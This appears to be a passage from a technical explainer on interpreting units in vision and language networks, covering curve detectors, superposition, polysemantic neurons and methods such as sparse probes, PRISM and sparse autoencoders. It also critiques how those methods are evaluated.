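The network builds its curve detectors mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early curve unit to a later one with the same orientation, and the positive weights in this grid form a curve. The later unit's activation therefore rises when the early unit fires at points along that curve. Early units for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along that curve. Across curve units with different orientations, the pattern of weights rotates to match the unit's orientation.

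A claim about what a unit computes requires this kind of evidence, which the responses to images could not provide. It also helps to explain the earlier observation that curve units in the preceding layers respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, while those in 3b don't. The negative weights may cancel that response. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Hundreds of small contributions could add up to a weak activation.

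The curve units' outgoing weights connect them mainly to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, which use the curve units in the expected way. This rules out the possibility that the curve units are like the dog unit, whose output made no difference to the network, but it doesn't measure how much the network depends on them. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether removing a curve-selective neuron would reduce accuracy on images with curves, and none of the seven arguments shows whether it would.

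The last argument is a reconstruction. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the curve units work. The handmade units' activations approximated the originals' across a range of radii and orientations. If the account had left out something essential to detecting curves, the handmade network should have failed. But different mechanisms can give similar responses to the same drawings, as the wrong candidates did when researchers tried to tell one known network from another. The reconstruction is more convincing than a good fit alone because the researchers derived its design from the original weights. It doesn't establish how well the handmade units would match the originals on photographs.

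### Weak activations

Unit 3b:379 fires on 11% of crops, usually very weakly. To find out what those weak activations represent, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at opposing orientations and unrelated images. Almost all the strongly activating images contained curves, but many of the weakly activating ones did not seem to.

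Cammarata and colleagues argue that counting images gives weak activations too much importance, since an activation affects later layers in proportion to its size. They therefore weighted each image by its activation. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation.

We can estimate the corresponding purity because the researchers found that the unit's positive activations follow an exponential distribution. If T is the average activation when the unit fires, then

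share of firings above kT = e^(−k)
share of total activation above kT = (1 + k)e^(−k)

At k = 3, for example, the strongest 5% of firings provide 20% of the total activation. Purity would be lowest if curves and imperfect curves caused all the strongest activations and none of the weaker ones. In that case, setting (1 + k)e^(−k) to 0.55 gives k ≈ 1.5 and a purity of about 22%. If curves and imperfect curves were equally common at every level of activation, purity would be 55%. They are more common at high levels, so the true figure, going by Cammarata's labels, should lie between 22% and 55%. One of the best-studied units in the field may therefore fire on something other than its labelled concept most of the time.

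The labels are uncertain. Cammarata found subtle curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images, partly because he began to see afterimages. When the researchers visualised what had contributed to the unit's activations, they found faint curves in many images that he had not labelled as curves. They suggest that the unit may be better than people at detecting curves. However, these visualisations draw on earlier units that detect lines and curves, so they will tend to show curves whenever 3b:379 fires. The evidence would be more convincing if several people who knew nothing about the unit found the same faint curves in enlarged, high-contrast crops.

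The researchers don't give a hit rate, because labelling errors would dominate it. Suppose clear curves that strongly activate the unit make up 0.1% of crops. The unit is silent on 89% of crops, so mislabelling 1% of those as curves would add false curves equal to 0.89% of all crops. The unit's hit rate would then appear to be about 10%, even if it had fired on every real curve.

The units also respond more strongly, for unknown reasons, when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the marks around a clock face. The researchers call this "combing" and have found it in several models. They suggest several explanations, including the spokes of wheels and a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors, but don't favour any of them.

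Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these units to fire and that any other stimuli that do so are rare or produce weaker activations. Weak activations to other stimuli could therefore still be common, as the hand labels suggest.

### Missing orientations

The tuning curves of the ten units also leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to cover the missing ones.

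In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested their features with the same kind of drawings. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at the missing orientations. One double curve unit split mainly into two features for single curves and a third that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. In these, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the single-curve features rose.

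Gorton describes the work as a very early report and presents selected examples. If these are representative, the family claim is true of the layer but not of the ten units alone, because the layer represents some orientations through combinations of units. A researcher could interpret all ten units correctly and still not fully explain how the network detects curves.

### Five colour units

The curve researchers collected their arguments over several years. *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, from 2026, requires a unit to meet explicit criteria of completeness, falsifiability and relevance all at once. In the ordinary sense of these words, an interpretation is complete if it covers all of a unit's behaviour, falsifiable if some result could refute it, and relevant if the unit matters to the network. By these standards, the curve work is strong on falsifiability but weaker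 on completeness because of the weak activations, and it addresses relevance only indirectly.

The study combines ablation with three other kinds of experiment. Synthetic stimuli let researchers change colour while keeping shape the same, and sorting natural images checks that the result isn't limited to artificial ones. Researchers can then edit the input to separate a colour from the objects that usually have it. For example, if a unit fires on photographs of bananas, they can turn the bananas blue. A unit for yellow should stop firing, whereas a unit for bananas of any colour should continue.

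Earlier work had developed some of these techniques separately. *Color Representation in CNNs* measured the colour selectivity of single units using ImageNet photographs and synthetic versions of them. *Color for object recognition* searched 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for the patches that most activated each unit in three networks, divided each patch into segments by colour, and varied the hue and strength of colour in each segment independently. A unit's responses to the altered patches show which part's colour matters, which a list of top photographs cannot show.

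Five units met all three criteria. They come from the convolutional network ResNet50 and the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. Some are excitatory, meaning a certain range of colours raises their activation. Inhibitory units respond less when their colours are present, so the photographs that activate them most might have nothing in common except the absence of a colour, which people would struggle to guess from nine pictures.

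The study also validated bimodal selectivity, which means that the tuning curve has two peaks. *Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1* tests for this in monkeys by fitting waves to a cell's response r around the colour wheel. In a simplified form, with θ as the hue,

r(θ) = c + A cos(θ − α) + B cos(2(θ − β))

The term with A has one peak, and the term with B has two, on opposite sides of the colour wheel. Of 595 cells, 110 were tuned to colour, and only 3 of those had two peaks.

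Bimodal units show why completeness is a useful criterion. If a unit responds equally to orange and blue, the label "orange" covers only half of its behaviour. The unit could be called polysemantic, or it may respond to a single property, distance from grey along the orange–blue axis, since the two colours are roughly opposite on the colour wheel. This single-property explanation wouldn't work for two colours that aren't opposites.

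Five successes are enough to refute the view that no single unit can be rigorously understood, but we can't estimate how common such units are without knowing how many candidates failed. The number of candidates also affects how convincing each success is, because a large enough search will find some units that pass by chance. Repeating the tests on the chosen units with new images would remove most of these false successes.

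Units with attractive tuning curves are most likely to fail the relevance criterion. The number-tuned units discussed earlier may be an example. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* used pruning to keep only the units most relevant to behaviour, and found that number-tuned units were not critical to how the network's units collectively represent number. Because this result is about the representation, it doesn't by itself show what would happen if one removed these units during a counting task.

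### Properties that researchers can vary

Curves and colours are unusually easy to test. Covering 36 orientations and 20 radii takes only 720 drawings of curves, and neighbouring drawings are similar enough that it is reasonable to assume the response changes smoothly between them, though the curve units' sudden jumps suggest this may not always hold. Testing a dog unit would mean varying breed, age, posture, lighting and much else. Ten properties with five values each already give almost 10 million combinations, and the list might still omit the property that matters.

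A few other families of units are similarly convenient to test. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Researchers hadn't expected these units, but could draw suitable stimuli after finding them. *IRIS* (2026) uses patterns at various angles to measure the orientation tuning of units in vision transformers. It tests each unit at the spatial frequency (the fineness of the pattern) where the unit appears most selective for orientation. Choosing the best of several frequencies inflates the measured selectivity, so a fairer test would choose the frequency using one set of patterns and measure selectivity on another.

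Varying one property of the input, even one that is easy to vary, can't show whether a unit also responds to something else. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP has many units selective for text, especially in its deepest layers, and a smaller number of multimodal colour units. If a unit responds to both red things and the printed word "red", testing it with coloured patches won't reveal its response to the word.

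For more abstract concepts, Olah and colleagues suggest relying more on the weights, because designing stimuli takes a lot of effort. They give the example of an InceptionV1 unit that responds to dogs' heads facing in either direction. Over several layers, the network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each inhibits the other before later units combine them. A unit for heads with necks receives positive input from head detectors only on the appropriate side of the neck. This wiring is specific enough to refute the alternative that the network merely detects a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. If the interpretation is right, moving the head to the wrong side of the neck should lower the activation. But reading the weights works only if the earlier units have reliable interpretations, so mistakes in one layer can carry over to the next.

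*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for changes to an image that leave a unit's activation roughly the same, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a property in advance. It repeats the search ten times for each unit from different random starting points. For hidden units in ResNet50, the resulting images showed which transformations of a unit's preferred region had little effect on its activation. A person still has to work out what these images have in common, so the images are better for suggesting properties to vary than for confirming a label.

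### The same unit in other networks

If independently trained networks develop the same unit, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Olah and colleagues found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared features across networks systematically.

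A systematic search can match each unit with the unit in another network whose activations are most similar on the same images. Olah and colleagues point out that this can pair units that detect different things, such as a fur texture and a dog's body. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 photographs show a dog and 600 show fur, including all 500 with dogs. If one unit fires on exactly the dogs and the other on exactly the fur, the correlation between them is

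(500 × 10,000 − 500 × 600) / √(500 × 9,500 × 600 × 9,400) ≈ 0.91

Most people would take that as a match, but Olah and colleagues would prefer researchers to characterise the feature separately in each network, then check that the weights that produce it have the same structure.

Rosetta neurons are units that match across networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares them with other units to see whether they are more likely to have a single meaning. Each of its five trials uses 100 Rosetta neurons and 100 randomly chosen other units, with activations recorded over 50,000 images. A judge looks at the images that activate a unit most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it fired, and decides whether one visual feature explains them all. The random units provide a proper baseline. But the instructions allow the judge to accept a feature that is hard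 to name, and the top images can't show whether the unit responds more weakly to other things.

A unit could also recur for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned. Units tuned to number appeared even in a network with scrambled weights, so researchers should check how many matches they find between untrained networks. Networks trained on similar photographs can also learn the same misleading shortcuts. For example, two networks could each develop the leash-and-lawn unit described earlier, and the two units would match.

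## Why do some units respond to unrelated things, and how should they be tested?

InceptionV1 has a unit that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and no single word describes what it does. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a network would develop such units, and how to test a unit depends on the reason. If two features share a unit because the network has too few units to give each its own, the network may read each feature from a combination of units. If a unit responds to a particular combination of conditions, testing each condition separately will miss what it does.

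### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features into a shorter list of hidden numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

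x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Because the researchers invented the features, they know exactly what the network should represent, which nobody knows for networks trained on photographs or text.

The simplest case has two features and one hidden number. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂ and

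x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If the inputs are 0.8 and 0, the outputs are also 0.8 and 0, because ReLU changes the second output from −0.8 to 0. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. Sharing therefore works well only if the two features are rarely active together.

We can calculate when sharing the hidden number gives a lower error than leaving one feature out. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features have an importance of 1. The expected error is p/3 − p²/4 if the network leaves out one feature and always outputs its average, and p²/3 if the two features share the hidden number.

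| Each feature is active on | Error if one is ignored | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| every input | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| half of inputs | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Whether sharing helps also depends on the second feature's importance. If its importance is only 0.1 and each feature is active half the time, the loss is 0.010 when the network ignores the second feature and 0.046 when the two features share the hidden number. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of sparsity and importance, the second feature switched abruptly between not being represented, sharing the hidden number with the first, and being the only feature represented. Without the ReLU on the output, sharing never reduces the loss, because nothing removes the interference.

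Larger versions behaved similarly. A network with five hidden numbers, trained on 20 features that were always active, kept the five most important ones. Networks trained on sparser features stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

This model applies no nonlinearity to its hidden values, so there is no reason to treat them as units. The researchers therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 copies and examined the one with the lowest error. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

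This shows that superposition can produce polysemantic units, but not that it produces most of the polysemantic units in real networks. A ReLU in the hidden layer does not help the network rebuild its input, which the researchers consider a significant weakness of that version. They also say it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

The toy networks tended to overlap features that rarely occur together and to separate features that often occur together. Different real networks might therefore combine the same unrelated features in one unit, so finding a unit in several networks is weak evidence that it has one meaning.

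### Scarce capacity, accidents and useful mixtures

Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a hidden dimension each feature gets. If Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, this share is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. The two features above that share one hidden number have D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½ each. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this kind of share as a limited resource. In their toy model, the best allocation gives the most important features a whole dimension, gives less important ones a fraction and leaves out the least important. This complements the superposition explanation by describing which features will have to share.

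Scarcity isn't necessary, though. According to Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, features can end up on the same unit by accident even when there are plenty of units. A network starts with random weights, so two features may happen to favour the same unit, and training can strengthen the overlap. Suppose each of n features starts out favouring one of m units at random. The expected number of pairs that favour the same unit is

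n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 units, about five pairs of features would share a unit by chance, even though there are ten units per feature. Training might still separate some of these pairs. If such accidents are common, making a network larger won't quickly get rid of its polysemantic units.

A mixture can also be useful. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to mixtures of task conditions, and these varied mixtures let later neurons compute more functions of the task. To see why, suppose an animal has to act when exactly one of two conditions, x and y, holds. No threshold on a weighted sum of x and y can do this, because the sum would have to be high for either condition alone but low for both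 together. A neuron that fires only when both hold solves the problem, since

x + y − 2xy

is 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise. This neuron has a perfectly good description, "x and y together". A researcher who varied only x or only y would miss it, so the test has to cross the two conditions, as the test with dogs and lawns did.

Polysemanticity is an observation about units, and superposition is one explanation for it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a layer of two units represents only two features, one by the activations (1, 0.5) and the other by (0.5, 1). Both units are polysemantic because they respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many units as features. If a researcher can find the right change of axes, it will recover both features exactly. When a layer represents more features than it has units,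 no change of axes can give every feature its own axis.

A unit may also look polysemantic because the researcher doesn't recognise what its inputs have in common. If a unit fires on violins, spiders' webs and suspension bridges, it may be responding to three unrelated things, or to stretched strings. Testing it on pictures of a tennis racket and a clothes line would help to distinguish these explanations.

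### One unit, two features

Suppose three features, A, B and C, each occur alone on 1% of inputs, and drive two units as follows:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Among 10,000 inputs, unit 1 fires at full strength on the 100 that contain A and at 0.7 on the 100 that contain C. The 100 inputs that activate it most strongly all contain A, so a researcher would label it "A". This label has a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of only about 1%, but its purity is 50%, because half of the inputs that make the unit fire contain C instead of A.

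The label also has a correlation of 0.82 with the activations, which would have placed it among the best of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL. Ablation would seem to confirm the label too, because setting unit 1 to zero removes A completely. But a researcher who checked only the effect on A would miss that the ablation also changes C's activations from (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 0.7), which look like a weak B.

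Three changes to the tests would reveal the problem. Sampling from every range of activation would turn up inputs with C around 0.7. Grouping the inputs that make the unit fire by their content would then separate A from C, and each group could have its own description. Finally, we should score the descriptions together, counting an input as a match if any of them applies:

| Description of unit 1 | Hit rate | Purity | F1 |
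|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| C | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| A or C | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| A, C or D | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |

D is an unrelated feature that also occurs alone on 1% of inputs and doesn't activate the unit. Adding D to the list lowers the hit rate, so a researcher can't improve the joint score just by making the list longer. A researcher who reported only the best single description would miss the difference between the last two rows.

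Research on image networks suggests that many more units appear polysemantic when they are tested across their whole range of activations. An earlier study found that 31% of units were polysemantic at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined all ranges of activation in 128 randomly chosen units and classified about 85% as polysemantic. The two figures come from different studies, and both depend on people's judgements about which concepts are related. The method also assigned some ranges of activation labels that apply to almost every image, which suggests that the unit was not responding to anything specific in those ranges.

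### Finding features spread over several neurons

In the example, neither unit identifies C by itself, but their sum is 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.4 for C, so a threshold of 1.2 picks out C. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for combinations like this in language models. They trained sparse probes, linear classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe works with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information. The researchers tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

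Some of the features were compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each of 21 compounds, the researchers looked for neurons that fired on the whole phrase but not when either word was paired with a different word. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but in a much larger collection of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" but otherwise had little in common. Adding their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

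Even a large list of top examples would have been misleading. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples for one of these neurons were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

The compound words are some of the most direct evidence of superposition in real language models, but a probe that improves with more neurons doesn't always indicate superposition. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model could have separate neurons for different sports, and a probe for "athlete" would then need all of them even if each had a single meaning. Checking which neurons fire together can distinguish this case from superposition, since only one of the sport neurons should fire for a given athlete. This check doesn't help with a feature such as "living female footballer", because a model could represent it with separate neurons for being alive, being female and football, which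 would all fire at once.

The choice of negative examples is just as important. If a researcher tests a "politician" neuron on politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people's names in general will pass. If all the examples are names, a neuron for anything political will pass.

One neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95 in the test data, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. Such a gap arises easily when the test data contain too few tokens from outside titles, because the share of a neuron's activations that fall on a concept depends on how common the concept is. Gurnee and colleagues found that the other activations were on section titles, so the label was too narrow and "title" would have been better.

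Other neurons, mostly in the middle layers, seemed to have one meaning. These respond to the context of a whole passage, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. One fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, ablating one French neuron increased the error on French text by only 0.2%.

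Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that a random sample would miss it. They suggest looking at the examples that activate a neuron most within kinds of text where the labelled feature should be almost absent.

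### Do different features have different ranges?

Unit 1 in the example is polysemantic, but we can still tell A from C by its activation, which is 1 for A and 0.7 for C. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose interpreting such ranges instead of giving the whole neuron a label. For each concept, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations on texts about it, and assign the concept the range

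[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

Researchers report that activations for each concept roughly follow a bell curve and that the curves for different concepts overlap only a little in the neurons most active for a concept.

To test the ranges, they tried to make models lose the ability to recognise one category of text while leaving the others intact. They either set the chosen neurons to zero on every input or did so only when the activation fell within the category's range. These are accuracy changes in percentage points:

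| Model and task | Target category, whole neurons | Target category, ranges | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81 | −78 | −15 | −2 |
| GPT-2, news topics | −87 | −85 | −16 | −6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | −99 | −99 | −91 | −66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93 | −94 | −66 | −48 |

Zeroing only the ranges consistently did less damage to the other categories. In Llama, though, those categories still dropped by 48 to 66 points, so the ranges didn't isolate the target category. The overlap between bell curves may explain why. If another category's mean is two standard deviations away and its spread is the same, about 69% of its activations still fall inside the target's range, compared with 31% at three standard deviations.

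Zeroing a range also changes fewer activations than zeroing the whole neuron, so we would expect it to do less damage even if the range had no meaning. A fairer baseline would be another range that contains the same number of activations. The experiments also altered 50% of the neurons in a layer of GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, so we can learn little from them about any one neuron. And these "neurons" are coordinates of the model's hidden state, where no nonlinearity makes the individual axes special.

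Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one category. The groups of most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. But a neuron that responds to any film review would be in both groups while having only one meaning.

Ranges become less useful when features vary in strength. Suppose A and C can each take any strength between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Unit 1's activation then ranges from 0 to 1 for A and from 0 to 0.7 for C. Every input with an activation above 0.7 contains A, but only 41% of those below 0.7 do, and no choice of ranges can separate the two features. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes similar overlap in language models. A neuron's groups of related tokens extended across several ranges, and the tokens became more alike as activation increased. Sampling by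 range is therefore a good way to discover several meanings, but we can't assume that each meaning will have its own range.

### Writing several descriptions

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups texts by content instead. For each unit, PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts whose average activation is in the top 1% and sorts them into five groups. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then describes what the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each group have in common. To score a description, the researchers generate new texts that fit it and calculate the probability that such a text activates the unit more than a control text does (the AUC).

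In GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions of a unit had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4's single descriptions. However, choosing the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions are wrong. The best of five descriptions taken from other units still scored 0.65. The improvement from 0.65 to 0.85 is therefore good evidence that at least one of PRISM's descriptions usually fits. The average over all five was 0.65, so a typical PRISM description did about as well as GPT-4's.

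PRISM would also mislabel unit 1 from the example. The top 1% of inputs all contain A, so its label would leave out C. The AUC wouldn't reveal the omission. A always activates the unit more than anything else does, so the label "A" would get a perfect AUC despite its purity of 50%.

Asking for exactly five groups can also make a unit that responds to one thing appear to respond to several. If a unit responds to a single common word, for example, the excerpts could still form groups about cooking, sport and politics. The excerpts given to Gemini have the activating words in brackets, so it may detect that they are the same. To identify such cases, PRISM measures how similar the five descriptions are. The evidence that this measure agrees with human judgement comes from one of the researchers, who rated six examples.

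*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. A language model drafts explanations of a neuron's strongest examples, and another step splits them into single conditions. NeuronScope then groups similar conditions, picks one from each group and rewrites it repeatedly, using the correlation between predicted and actual activations as feedback. In three recent language models, it found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

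The comparison is with NeuronScope's own descriptions before rewriting, so it shows that the feedback helps, but not that the method beats others. Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope with an outside method only through examples. Each round of rewriting also keeps the best of eight candidates, so if the reported scores used the same texts as this selection, part of the improvement would be due to chance.

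A neuron with several descriptions doesn't necessarily respond to several unrelated things. One Llama neuron's three descriptions were the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. The last includes the other two, so the neuron could respond to towns in general, and most strongly to Rolla. The researchers also chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so the averages may not apply to the rest.

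Neither method reports how much of a unit's firing its descriptions explain together. A researcher could randomly sample the inputs that activate the unit and count how many fit at least one description. Testing the unit on new examples of each description would give that description's hit rate. A control set of shuffled descriptions, like the one in the PRISM study, would show how well a list of that length does by chance.

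### Sparse autoencoder features need the same tests

Interpreting SAE features instead of units can help with superposition, but SAE features can also respond to unrelated things. A good SAE would turn the two units in the example into three features, one each for A, B and C. An SAE with only two features could instead learn the directions for A and B and rebuild C as 0.7 of each. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the feature for A would have a purity of 50%, the same as unit 1.

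In the PRISM study, descriptions of SAE features scored lower than descriptions of neurons. The best of five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.57 for features in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for features in Gemma, compared with 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for neurons in Llama. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't show which kind of unit is easier to describe. SAE features are also inactive on most text, and if the generated texts fail to activate a feature, its AUC will be close to 0.5 even if the description is nearly right. Haider and colleagues found that activation ranges helped with SAE features too. Zeroing a feature only within a category's range suppressed that category about as well as zeroing the whole feature, and did less damage to other categories. This suggests that some SAE features also respond to more than one thing.

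A high score for a description doesn't show that the network learned the feature either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model write explanations. They then gave the language model examples with certain words marked and had it judge, from the explanation alone, whether those were the words that activated the feature.

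In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, though the difference was larger in the smallest models than in the largest. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word appeared, so that the network received no consistent information about the text.

The explanations for the random networks weren't necessarily wrong. A network with random weights still receives different numbers for different words, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one particular word, and such a feature is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues looked for this by measuring how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share pᵢ of the total activation falls on token i, the spread is the entropy

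H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 0 bits for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained networks, entropy increased in later layers. In the random ones it tended to be lower and did not show the same increase, so their features remained tied to one or a few words.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that average explanation scores can't show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks, a precaution that was also needed for the number-tuned units. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a feature that fires on many unrelated words also has high entropy. Controlled changes of context, such as comparing "table" in French and English sentences, are more informative.

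## Are most units really polysemantic?

The best-known example of a polysemantic unit is 4e:55, a channel in one of InceptionV1's later layers. *Zoom In*, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, describes it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, has since changed his mind. He argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, that 4e:55 responds to a V shape and that most units in modern networks have one main job.

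### Cats, cars and V shapes

A cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle both contain a V, but showing that the V matters requires pictures of other things. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the unit, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames activate it too. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

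| Picture | "Cats and cars" predicts | "V shapes" predicts | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face, car at an angle | fires | fires | fires |
| Fox, flames, pool table corner, bullet train | silent | fires | fires |
| Snail's shell | silent | silent | silent |
| Round-faced cat, car with a rounded front | fires | silent | none mentioned |

The second row favours the new label, since a cat and car detector would not be expected to respond to a pool table. The snail's shell does not distinguish between the two labels, because both predict no response. The dobermann is neither a cat nor a car, but its long head tapers towards the nose, and someone could reasonably call that a V. If it is a V, the unit's lack of response counts against the new label.

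How a researcher finds such pictures also matters. If the unit fires on just 1% of ImageNet, it fires on more than 10,000 photographs, and anyone who searches them for V shapes will find some. The pool table is good evidence only if someone picked it for its shape before checking the activation.

HeadTopics reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the unit does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. The unit might still respond more strongly to a V when it belongs to a cat or a car. Photographs of Persian cats, which have round faces, would help settle this, as would plain drawings of Vs at various angles, like those researchers used for the curve detectors. The label also has to account for the unit's response to cat legs.

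Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. By Leavitt and Morcos's standard, an insight that comes so easily needs more testing than usual. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, Cammarata also says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such units, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

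### Recursive generalization

For many mixtures that have no common shape, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a unit starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One language-model unit first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the unit polysemantic.

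Recursive generalization predicts that each new meaning a unit acquires will be close to one it already had, whereas superposition predicts that knowing one of a unit's meanings tells you almost nothing about the others.

A long enough chain can connect almost any two meanings. For example, someone who knows nothing about InceptionV1 could link cats to cars through cat's-eyes, the reflectors set into roads. Snapshots of a network during training can test a chain such as "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself", because the three should appear in that order. A useful control would pair meanings from different units at random and count how often a judge finds a plausible chain between them.

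Even if the chain is real, someone who wants to predict the unit's activation still needs all three meanings. The label "iy", for example, doesn't cover "do it yourself". Cammarata seems to accept this, since he recommends treating a unit with two or three meanings as one unit with a few grouped meanings, but he disputes that the grouping is arbitrary.

He also withdraws *Zoom In*'s example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog units. Spreading a feature is useful only if later units read the combination, and he now says none do. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. The compound words that Gurnee and colleagues studied are partial evidence, because three neurons together picked out "social security" when none could alone. But the combination was read by a probe, and the model's later layers may not read it.

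The case also rests on retrained versions of InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% were easy to interpret after architectural improvements, with no change in model size or training data. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the smaller ones, a single unit responded to many kinds of car rather than to cars and something unrelated. If this result holds up, it counts against the idea that a shortage of units forces unrelated features to share a unit, at least in this network.

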